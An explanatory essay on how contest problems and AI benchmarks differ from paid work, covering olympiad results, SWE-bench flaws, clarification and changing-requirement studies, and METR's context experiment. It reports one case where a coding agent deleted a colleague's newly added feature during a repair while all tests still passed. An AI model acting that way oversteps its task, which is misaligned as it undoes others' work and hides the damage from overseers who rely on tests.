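# How contest and benchmark tasks differ from economically valuable work

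## Contest problems, benchmark items and paid work

Researchers, companies and newspapers judge artificial intelligence (AI) by its results on three kinds of task. A contest task is a problem written for a competition with fixed rules and a time limit, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or a programming contest, and its setter already has a solution. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Paid work is whatever an employer or client pays somebody to do, and the finished product, or deliverable, goes to a person who decides whether it is good enough.

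Most public claims about AI progress rest on contests and benchmarks because they produce scores. People then treat these scores as a rough indication of how well AI can do paid work. The indication is more reliable when the tasks closely resemble that work.

### An olympiad paper

The IMO is a yearly competition for school pupils, and each country sends a team of up to six. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours. Contestants may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. Each solution earns between 0 and 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

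*IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (Evan Chen, 2026) reproduces the contest's first problem with a solution. The problem starts with 2026 whole numbers greater than 1 on a blackboard. Confucius picks two numbers greater than 1 and replaces one with their greatest common divisor and the other with their least common multiple divided by that divisor. He repeats this as long as at least two numbers greater than 1 remain. Starting from just 4 and 6, he would get 2 and 6, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 6, and stop. Contestants had to prove that he always ends with exactly one number greater than 1, and that this number does not depend on his choices.

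The proof is short once one sees it. If the two numbers share a factor greater than 1, the move lowers the product of everything on the board, which can happen only finitely many times. If they don't, one of them becomes a 1 and stays a 1, so the moves must eventually end. The second half uses the number of times a given prime divides each number on the board. A move on two numbers with counts x and y, where x is no larger than y, changes the counts to x and y − x, which leaves the greatest common divisor of all the counts unchanged. The last number's count must therefore equal that divisor, whichever moves Confucius made.

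The same paper had a geometry problem and a game about dividing a stick. The answer to the game is a formula, but a contestant who finds the right answer without proving it gets at most 1 of the 7 points, as the research organisation Epoch AI explained in a preview of the 2025 contest.

Such a problem takes a lot of work before any contestant sees it. Countries submit proposals with solutions, and the proposals must be new to competitions. A jury of team leaders picks the six problems, settles the wording and approves a marking scheme in advance. During the first half hour, contestants can send the jury written questions about anything unclear in the wording. The organisers also write guides for the graders with every approach they can find, and the guide for the last problem of 2024 had seven solutions.

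### A programming contest

In a programming contest, entrants submit code and a machine runs it. The best-known contest for university students is the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). At its 2025 world finals in Baku, 139 teams had five hours, and only perfect solutions earned points (Google DeepMind, 2025). A perfect solution passes test cases that the entrants cannot see (TechRepublic, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*). The school-level counterpart, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), gives contestants a small grading program to try their code on, but it differs from the official one (IOI 2025, *Contest Rules*). The same rules limit a source file to 50 KiB and its compilation to 10 seconds.

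Here is an invented problem in that style. An online shop packs the items of an order in a fixed sequence and may close a parcel and start a new one after any item. The carrier sells several parcel sizes, each with a maximum weight and a price. Given the item weights and the price list, a program must print the lowest total shipping charge within two seconds. There are at most 200,000 items and 20 parcel sizes, all weights and prices are whole numbers, and no item is too heavy for the largest parcel.

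Suppose a parcel of up to 1 kg costs €5 to send and one of up to 5 kg costs €9, and the items weigh 600, 600, 3,000 and 900 grams. They weigh 5.1 kg together, so they need at least two parcels. The 3 kg item needs a €9 parcel and any other parcel costs at least €5, so the lowest possible total is €14. The shop can achieve this by sending the 900-gram item separately.

A beginner's program would take each item in turn and try every possible starting point for the parcel that ends there. With 200,000 items, that makes about 20 billion combinations, far too many to check in two seconds. A faster program makes each parcel of a given size reach back as far as its weight limit allows, because leaving fewer items for the earlier parcels never costs more. That leaves at most 20 candidates per item, or 4 million in all. The setter chose the input limits so that the faster program finishes in time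 and the beginner's doesn't. The hidden tests will include an order of the maximum size, an order with one item, and a parcel that weighs exactly its limit, and the setter has a program that passes all of them.

### A benchmark item

AI benchmarks use much of the same design. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions collected from specialists in dozens of subjects. Each question is either multiple-choice or has a short answer that a program can match against a key, and each has a known solution meant to be unambiguous and easy to verify. One published sample question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

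Before a question could enter Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers put it to leading models of the time and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate training then checked the remaining questions. The questions are therefore very hard, but they are limited to ones with short, settled answers. Phan and colleagues call the benchmark "closed-ended" and say that a high score would suggest expert ability on closed-ended academic questions.

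### High scores and unfinished jobs

AI went from promising to nearly perfect on tasks like these in about two years. At the 2024 olympiad, a Google system solved four of the six problems over two to three days. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42, a gold-medal score. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The olympiad's own graders marked that system's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote became the first to score 42, as Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei announced a perfect score of its own the same week. Seven of that year's 666 human contestants also scored 42, according to The Standard's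 *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

AI systems also did well in contest programming. At the 2025 ICPC finals, Google's Gemini solved 10 of the 12 problems, and an OpenAI system solved all 12 within the five hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's score would have taken first place.

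FrontierMath was the last of these benchmarks to be mostly solved. It is Epoch AI's set of unpublished mathematics problems, which range from undergraduate level to a research-level group called Tier 4. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* says that humans have derived the answers. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its runs from every model and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it guessed that those models would not solve more than 70% even with unlimited attempts. A later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 38% on Tier 4. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the second version of Tier 4.

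OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems probably does not explain much of that last number. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems, including their solutions. But Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, scored 87.8% in the same table. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch AI also found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the problems OpenAI could see and its results on those OpenAI could not.

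AI models have not taken over whole jobs nearly as fast as they have improved on these tests, though a person with the same record would be in great demand. Early in 2026, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the tests meant to show that it could not replace a researcher. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recounts that the company therefore asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully take over the work of an entry-level colleague, and that they said no. GPT-6 Astra's launch table shows a similar split. The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test for agents, meaning AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser, files and a command line.

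That table is not conclusive by itself, because some tasks are simply harder than others. The model scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design that is also in the professional group. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which has a fairly clear test of success because it requires working attacks on known software flaws.

The AI engineering newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and concluded that it could do what a junior AI engineer is paid to do: watch training runs, find faults, fix them and restart the runs. The newsletter put the cost at $100 for two days, against $200 to $1,000 a day for a person. Its writers are experts who knew exactly what to ask for, so this is better evidence that the model can do the engineer's tasks than that it can do the whole job. Mathematicians also seem to be giving AI parts of their work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the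 share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging help from AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, but only 6% credit it with a substantial part of the research.

Real work differs from contests in more than length and depth. In 2025, the mathematician Emily Riehl attributed the difference to those two things in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. Riehl wrote that a research problem can take nine years where an exam takes nine hours, and quoted Kevin Buzzard, who arrived at Cambridge with an olympiad gold medal but was of no use to any research mathematician there. This explained a lot at the time, but it explains less now that AI systems have proved new theorems, including a tighter bound on the gaps between prime numbers. A system that can do that but still cannot be left alone with an entry-level job is limited by something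 other than mathematical depth.

### Four properties

Olympiad problems, programming contest tasks and most benchmark items share four properties. They are well-specified, meaning the problem statement defines what counts as success. They are self-contained, meaning the statement also gives all the information needed beyond general knowledge of the subject. They are verifiable, meaning a result can be checked reliably and with little effort using an answer key, a set of tests or a proof checker (a program that confirms each step of a formal proof). They are also guaranteed to be solvable, because the setter knows that a solution exists, usually from having written one.

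These properties tend to occur together in tests because a careful setter supplies all of them, but a task can have one without the others. "Add up what we paid the carrier in March" is as well specified as any olympiad problem, but the person doing it has to find the invoices in somebody's email. "Make this paragraph clearer" comes with the whole paragraph but doesn't define "clearer".

Some mathematics problems have a known solution but can't be graded automatically, while others can be graded automatically but have no known solution. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes First Proof, a benchmark of ten questions from its creators' unpublished research. Humans had already solved them, but the answers are proofs, so experts have to grade them by hand. The paper also covers FrontierMath's Open Problems, a set of 14 questions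 that nobody had solved when they were added. A program can check any proposed solution to these, but there is no guarantee that one exists.

The olympiad is a borderline case because its proofs are written in ordinary prose and human judges have to read them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) points out that this made the AI results of 2025 an unusual sort of benchmark, which worked smoothly because the judges had decades of practice. Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, and institutions can create some of it.

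The four properties do not cover everything that can make a task hard for a model. For the same article, Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked AI systems in which step of the manual each part first appears. The goal is clear, the manual is provided, and the answers exist and are easy to check. The task takes a person less than half an hour, but the best models had difficulty with the pictures and scored only about 40% in May 2026.

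### Older accounts of the same difference

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, drew a similar distinction long before AI benchmarks existed. His paper "The Structure of Ill Structured Problems" (1973) lists the requirements for a well structured problem. There must be a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal and the permitted moves, and to describe accurately whatever part of the world the moves affect. All this must be possible with a practical amount of computation. A problem that fails any of these requirements is ill structured. Simon thought that nearly every problem the world presents is ill structured, and that solvers make it well structured as they work.

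Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The client's wishes include neither a test for a good house nor a list of shapes and materials to consider. The architect starts from memory. Thinking of a house brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, thinking of the structure brings to mind supports and a roof, and soon the architect is working on a definite problem, such as choosing a heating system. In Simon's account, the architect works on one well-structured piece after another, although the whole design is never well structured at any one moment. He admitted that a later piece may undo an earlier one.

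This seems right for the roof beams. Once the architect has fixed the span and the load, engineering tables give the size. But the architect can't tell from memory whether the family will want to sit in the kitchen in the evening, and the clients may not know until they see a drawing. Simon's theory allows for this, because his solver takes in new information from outside while working. It also allows for an architect who never asks, decides that the problem is "four bedrooms at the lowest cost per square metre", solves that problem flawlessly and delivers a house the clients hate. An architect can therefore arrive at a well-structured problem that isn't the one the client has. In a contest, the setter has already worked out what the problem is, so a contestant's score doesn't measure whether they could have done that themselves.

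Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught planning and design at Berkeley, were more pessimistic. In "Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning", also from 1973, they argued that some problems, which they called "wicked", never reach a settled form. To describe urban poverty well enough to act on it, a planner must already have picked a cause, such as low wages or bad schools, and that choice determines most of the remedy. Wicked problems also have no natural stopping point, and their solutions can be better or worse but never simply correct. Each attempt has lasting consequences, so a planner can't build a motorway just as an experiment. This description fits social policy better than it fits running a payroll, and most paid work probably falls somewhere between the two.

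Psychologists approached the subject through school exams. Ulric Neisser observed in 1976 that other people formulate academic problems and supply all the needed information at the start, and that these problems have little to do with the solver's ordinary experience. Robert Sternberg and Richard Wagner added that academic problems are well defined and usually have one correct answer and one way to reach it, while practical problems need reformulating, lack information and have several possible answers, each with drawbacks. Sternberg later claimed that the two kinds of problem draw on different abilities. Linda Gottfredson disputed the evidence for this claim in 2003, and it remains the weak part of the theory, but the description of the problems does not depend on it.

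Together, these authors cover clear goals, complete information and checkable answers. They say less about the guarantee that a solution exists, though Rittel and Webber mention that a planner may search for one and find none.

### The shipping problem as a request

At work, a software developer would get the shipping problem as a message from an online cookware shop: "Customers keep complaining about our shipping charges, please fix it."

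The developer opens the support inbox. One customer paid for shipping twice because the order left from two warehouses. Another saw the charge only on the last page of the checkout and felt tricked. A third thinks €14 is too much for shipping a frying pan and a lid, although the shop's software calculated it correctly from the carrier's prices. "Fix it" could mean correcting a sum, redesigning a page or charging less, and the owner may not have thought about which. The finance department keeps the contract that lists the carrier's current prices. The warehouse manager knows whether the warehouses could send their goods together but has never written it down.

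The contest program might still be useful, but writing it would be an afternoon's work in the middle of the job. The developer also has no hidden tests to check whether the job is done. If the complaints stop, the charges may now be right, or the customers may have gone elsewhere. There may not even be a shipping charge that covers the carrier's bill and that customers will accept when they buy a frying pan.

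## Clear goals and ambiguous or changing goals

A specification defines which results count as success. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) says it should contain the objective, the constraints, the available resources, the permissions and the conditions for completion. A task is well-specified if these determine, for every possible result, whether the client should accept it. Two competent people who read the specification would then agree on whether to accept a given result. The parcel problem easily meets this standard, since a total is either the lowest possible or it isn't.

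No task description spells out every requirement. Nobody tells a developer not to delete the customer list, but a developer who did so would still be at fault. A gap in the description only matters if a competent reader couldn't fill it from ordinary practice or the materials supplied.

Suppose the cookware shop's owner thinks about the complaints and sends the developer a better message: "Charge every order the lowest price we can ship it for." This can still go wrong in three ways.

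The owner's message to the developer may omit a requirement. The warehouse never packs cast-iron pans with glass lids because the pans crack them, but the owner doesn't think to mention this. The developer's program charges the customer €9 to ship a pan and its lid in one parcel, but the shop pays €14 to send two, so it loses €5 on each of these sales.

The message may also be ambiguous. Some orders leave from two warehouses, so the lowest price could mean the lowest if the goods stay where they are or the lowest after a van has brought them together. These two interpretations give different charges.

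The requirement may also change. On Wednesday the owner tries a first version, notices that adding a wooden spoon raises the charge from €5 to €9, and decides that customers would rather pay a flat €7. The owner's request on Monday was clear and the program met it, but the developer now has to remove the calculated charge from the checkout and keep the packing plan, which the warehouse has started to use.

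A careful reader can spot a double meaning in the text, but an omission is harder to notice because the message reads well without the missing part. The developer may only find out about it by talking to the packers. The developer couldn't have learned about the flat fee by asking questions on Monday, because the owner hadn't thought of it yet.

### From a GitHub issue to a test item

Benchmark makers have hundreds or thousands of tasks and can't answer questions about the wording the way an olympiad jury does, so they mostly remove ambiguity by discarding unclear tasks. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023.

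SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Each task starts with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request for one of 12 open-source Python projects. A programmer later resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that included tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass on the new code, so they check whether a change resolves the issue. Others pass on both, so they check whether a change breaks anything else. The AI system gets the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and solves the task if the change it writes passes every test.

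This procedure turns a conversation into an exam question but leaves out part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that the library ignored a setting called "copy" and asked whether they had missed something. The programmers eventually made a pull request that retired the setting and added a warning for anyone who used it. The hidden test checks for the exact wording of that warning, which the programmers settled on in a later discussion that the AI system is not shown.

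OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received even one rating of 2 or 3. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. The best score of its model GPT-4o rose from 16% to 33.2%. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. OpenAI thought it had probably removed some good tasks too.

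The screening still missed many flawed tasks. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI later had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of them had serious flaws. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark even if all the others are sound. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details that the issue did not specify. One set of tests, for example, called a new function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task did not describe. For example, one pull request had fixed three faults, but the task described only one.

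Some models passed such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter that the issue didn't ask for and that the project had introduced in a later release. The model's training data apparently included information about that release. A high score on an ambiguous task can therefore come from training data that shows how the project resolved the ambiguity.

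OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI attributed the problem to the issues and pull requests used to build the tasks. People write these for one another, often over long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, code and tests don't always form a clean, isolated task.

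Many of these flaws are just bad tests, such as those that depend on a function's name, which no client cares about. But where the issue itself was underspecified, the programmers had to work out together what they wanted, and SWE-bench doesn't include that step. Benchmark makers have to remove such tasks to keep the test fair, which leaves only the software tasks that a single message was enough to specify.

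### One message and no reply

OpenAI measured the effect of a less detailed brief by shortening the prompts in GDPval, its benchmark of office tasks written by experienced professionals (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The prompts were cut to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem, and the detailed format of the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, in particular because it struggled to work out the context.

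It is unclear what this shows about GPT-5. The short version left out directions to the data, so the experiment didn't test only the effect of an unclear goal. A new employee given the short version would also have asked a colleague, while GPT-5 could only guess. One could object that experiments like this measure the effect of being unable to ask questions and are weak evidence about the model's abilities.

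The objection applies to the best-known tests of paid work in general. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index (freelance projects, mostly multimedia) and APEX-Agents (tasks from banking, consulting and law). In all three, the AI system gets a single fixed prompt, works alone and hands in a single set of files. Human workers often go back and forth with a client to find out the goal, clarify requirements and get feedback.

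In a one-shot test, the AI system gets none of the help a human would have, but it does get a brief that somebody else has already made clear. So a high score doesn't show that the system could have worked out the job from the owner's first message, and a low score can't be the result of the system asking bad questions.

If agents struggle with ambiguous goals only because they can't ask for clarification, an agent that can ask questions should do about as well as one given complete written instructions. Several groups have tested this.

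### Agents that may ask

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that early agents asked the user questions only when their prompt explicitly told them to. The paper replaced the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified with summaries and gave the full text to a second model, which played the user.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to see. They took 300 programming tasks and database queries that the top models could mostly solve, and planted three to five gaps in each. Some gaps were missing information, as in a query about "quick pit stops" that didn't say how quick. Others were ambiguous terms, such as "the Middle East" without a list of countries. The rest were contradictions, as in a question about schools in northern California that named schools in the south. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who only answered questions aimed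 at a planted gap. To pass, the agent had to resolve every gap.

In April 2026, models did much worse when they had to ask for missing information. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask. On the programming tasks it fell from 69% to 9%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 67% to 1%. GPT-5.4 asked about only 27% of the gaps in the programming tasks and made its own assumptions about the rest.

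Claude Opus 4.6 often had to look at the databases to notice a gap. When Trinh and colleagues gave it only the text of the database tasks, without access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The developer in the shipping example likewise has to visit the warehouse to learn that there is anything to ask about pans and lids.

Agents can learn to ask useful questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model with rewards for well-aimed questions, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on. The leading models have also improved a great deal since April, when the best one solved 24% of all tasks. In late 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranks Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%, while GPT-6 Astra has 65.3%. Part of the rise may come from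 changes to the test, because Claude Opus 4.6, the model that scored 24% in April, has 38.3% in the same ranking.

AI models are still much worse at asking clarifying questions than at plain coding. Claude Opus 5 scored 57% on HiL-Bench, which takes half its tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Scale Labs reports that it scored 99.4% on the second version of SWE-Bench Pro.

The experiment closest to the shipping example is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt 100 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and may ask a simulated client any number of questions before it starts building, but none afterwards. It succeeds if the finished software passes every acceptance test.

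OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 of the 100 jobs without asking questions, 49 after asking, and 75 when it had the complete requirements in writing. Being able to ask therefore added 43 jobs, and a perfect conversation would have added another 26. The remaining 25 failed even with the complete requirements. The objection is right about the 43 jobs, because the 6% score is a poor measure of how well Luna can program. But the 26 jobs do reflect a failure to ask the right questions, because the simulated client knew all the requirements and would have answered.

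Misunderstanding explains only a little of that. When Li and colleagues later quizzed nine models about requirements the client had fully disclosed, the models got between 3% and 6% of them plainly wrong. Failing to ask some questions seems to have been a bigger problem for Luna.

GLM-5.3 Flash, the weakest model in the study, went from 5 jobs to 39 and then to 71. With a full brief, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, which passed 67 after asking questions. Li and colleagues did not run GPT-6 Astra with the full requirements, so it isn't clear how many of its 33 failures came from poor questions.

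All of these set-ups make the agent's task easier by fixing the goal in advance. Each planted gap in HiL-Bench has exactly one right answer. The client in SWE-Clar has a complete list of requirements, and another model checks its replies before the agent sees them. The selection also left out design work that is hard to judge objectively. An agent that does well here has shown that it can get a goal out of somebody who has one, but not that it can help somebody who is still deciding, such as a cookware shop owner working out what to charge.

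The timing of an agent's questions also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied missing information at different points of long tasks. Clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. Any clarification after the midpoint left agents worse off than if they had never asked. This fits the shop example, where a developer who gets a new price list on Thursday can swap it for the old one, but one who learns on Thursday that the shop wants a flat fee has built the wrong thing.

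### Requirements that arrive late

Real clients state some of their requirements only after the opening interview. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came up later.

Two experiments on this had opposite results. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) took 75 tasks from existing coding benchmarks and replaced the full description with a simulated user. This user is based on a type common in records of real coding sessions, a terse senior developer who starts with a vague request, inspects the code and adds requirements one at a time. The final tests stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 50.7% to 26.7%, and GPT-5.5's from 48% to 24.7%. In the failed runs, forgotten requirements were about as common as ordinary programming mistakes.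 Some failures were the test's fault, because the simulated user never mentioned a requirement.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, found that models completed more tasks when they got the requirements in stages. They tested 12 models on 61 tasks, and every version of a task had the same final requirements and tests. On average, the models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they got all the requirements at once, 51.6% when they got them in stages, and 64.1% when they were also told after each stage what was still broken.

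The results probably differ because some messages are clearer than others. Feng and colleagues' staged requests state each new requirement clearly, after the evaluator has checked which ones the software still lacks. Simon's architect also works on one definite piece at a time. In SWE-INTERACT, however, the agent has to work out the next piece from a curt remark. So a goal that arrives in parts need not be a handicap if somebody makes each part clear.

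Even with clear messages, the agents needed a lot of supervision. When a stage failed and the user reported the failure, only 15.4% of stages were fully correct after two more attempts. About 11% of the requirements that had worked at one check failed at a later one. Stronger models seem to need less help. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which rebuilt 109 tasks from records of real sessions between users and coding agents, stronger agents generally succeeded more often and with fewer corrections.

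### Requirements that change midway

In Feng and colleagues' staged tasks, every earlier requirement stays in force, so the client never changes their mind. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested real changes in *SWE-Shift*. They let an agent work on a coding task, saved its state partway through, and continued from that point twice, once with no change and once with a relevant change that still left the task possible to finish. All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.4% of the unchanged continuations and 24.8% of the changed ones.

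Only part of that drop comes from changing goals. Three of the 12 kinds of change concern what the client wants: a newly disclosed constraint, a correction, and a revised goal. The others include edits by a colleague, tools that start to work differently, and test results that go out of date. The standard for success is also higher after a change, because the agent must preserve work that is still valid and recheck the current state. But newly disclosed constraints were among the hardest changes. Thirteen systems never succeeded both with and without such a constraint, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, did so 16.2% of the time.

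Old instructions seem to hurt performance after a change. Huang and colleagues tried three aids on five of the weaker systems: a notice that something had changed, an updated view of the current state, and the removal of all dialogue from before the change. Removing the old dialogue helped most in four of the five. All three aids together added 6 to 9 percentage points, but every system stayed below 18%. Letting the agents work longer helped at first, then hardly at all.

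Such a failure can go unnoticed. In one of their cases, an agent was repairing a fault in Django, a web framework, when a colleague added a feature to the same code. The agent used the new feature for a while, then deleted it as part of its repair. All 39 of the original tests passed.

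## Self-contained tasks and work that depends on context

A task is self-contained if a qualified stranger could finish it using only the task statement and the files that come with it. Olympiad contestants work under roughly these conditions.

Work at the cookware shop would usually fail this test. Suppose the owner settles on the flat fee and writes to the developer: "Charge €7 per order from 1 June, but keep our free-shipping deals with restaurants." The developer understands the request but doesn't know which restaurants have a deal or what each deal covers.

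The developer can look up some of this. The signed agreements are in a folder on the shop's server, though finding them all may take a morning.

Other facts aren't written down, so the developer has to think to ask about them. For example, the sales manager promised one restaurant free shipping in a phone call last year, and would gladly tell the developer if asked.

The staff also have unwritten knowledge of how the shop works. They know that the folder called "final" is out of date, that one restaurant owner will call angrily over €7 while another won't notice, and that the accountant needs a week's warning before invoices change. No single question would bring all this out, and a new developer learns it over months, often by making mistakes.

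Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, use "context" to mean knowledge that experienced employees bring to a task but that is neither in its description nor known to most outside experts (Kwa, West et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). Their example is a programmer fixing a bug in software that he or she maintains. The programmer can use memory of past bugs to guess the cause, familiarity with the code to help find it, and knowledge of the organisation's priorities to decide whether a quick patch will do.

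### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the best-known account of knowledge that people can't put into words. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually can't say how. A witness may assemble a likeness for the police from pictures of noses and chins but still be unable to explain how they matched the pictures to their memory. In an earlier book, Polanyi worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright, which is to steer into a lean along a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of the lean. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

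Much of what the shop's staff know isn't tacit in this strict sense. Any of them could say that the "final" folder is out of date, but nobody has had a reason to. Knowing how to calm the angry restaurant owner is closer to knowing how to ride a bicycle. A company can write down facts like the state of the folder, but written instructions won't do much to teach a skill like calming the owner.

In "Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth" (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's observation to explain which work computers had taken over. Programmers could automate a task only if they could state its steps, Autor argued, as they could for bookkeeping and much clerical work. That left tasks that people do without knowing the rules. Some need judgement, intuition and persuasion, and mostly fall to managers and professionals. Others, such as cleaning and care work, need people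 to see, talk and adapt to their surroundings. Autor argued that this was why employment grew in both well-paid and badly paid jobs and shrank in middle-paid ones.

Autor saw two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify the surroundings, for example by laying out a warehouse to suit robots, or they can have a machine infer the rules from examples. In 2014 he thought the second method's results were still uneven. It has since worked very well for writing a persuasive paragraph, which was one of his examples of a tacit task. AI models learned to do this from an enormous number of paragraphs, without anybody stating the rules.

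No such collection exists for how one cookware shop deals with its restaurant customers. The paradox therefore probably matters most today where examples are few and private, which is truer of knowledge about a particular organisation than of skill at a trade.

### Newcomers in METR's code

METR's usual test tasks need little context, and its staff checked that a person could complete each one from the instructions. To see what happens without this check, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's code repositories and split one in two. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and gave some issues to outside contractors, who were skilled programmers but new to the code. They also tested three AI models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The maintainers graded the results by hand, as they would review a colleague's work.

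Four issues have times for both groups:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error about a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Change to a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min |
| One half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

The AI models did much worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. The easiest issue took a maintainer five minutes and only required simple comments in ten files, but the models failed it in all of about 30 attempts. METR had used other tests to predict how often a model would succeed on a task of a given length, and a five-minute task should have been easy. The failures are much less surprising if the issue is counted as a 93-minute task, based on the contractors' time, because even o1 succeeded only about half the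 time on tasks of around 39 minutes. Across the issues, the models' results fitted METR's predictions when Kwa and colleagues used the contractors' times.

Contractors sometimes didn't know a tool or had forgotten what a statistical term meant. The models knew the tools and terms, which can be learned from public examples, but they lacked local knowledge of the codebase and struggled with its larger context.

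The experiment was small. One contractor worked on a slightly different version of the issue, and the one who spent 113 minutes produced work that the maintainers wouldn't have accepted without changes. The three models are long out of date. The gap between the two groups of people is probably less dated, although a newcomer can now ask an AI model to explain the code.

### What a four-hour task means

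Under METR's method, an AI system that "does four-hour tasks" succeeds about half the time on tasks that take four hours for a skilled person who is new to the project. But a company that reads this claim probably wants to know how much of its own employees' time the system would save.

If insiders are 5 to 18 times as fast, one of them would finish the four-hour task in 13 to 48 minutes. Somebody also has to check the system's work. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade each attempt, and the contractors took 8. Easy issues took less time to grade, but on a five-minute job even a short check uses up much of the time saved.

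Dividing by 5 or 18 is probably wrong for longer tasks, though. The ratios in METR's four pairs vary a lot, while the contractors' extra time only varies from 64 to 93 minutes, as one would expect if a newcomer spends a little over an hour learning the code and then works at nearly the normal speed. An insider would then need about two and a half to three hours for the four-hour task, and the claim would be only a mild exaggeration. Four pairs are too few to show which calculation is right, and a bigger job may well require more learning.

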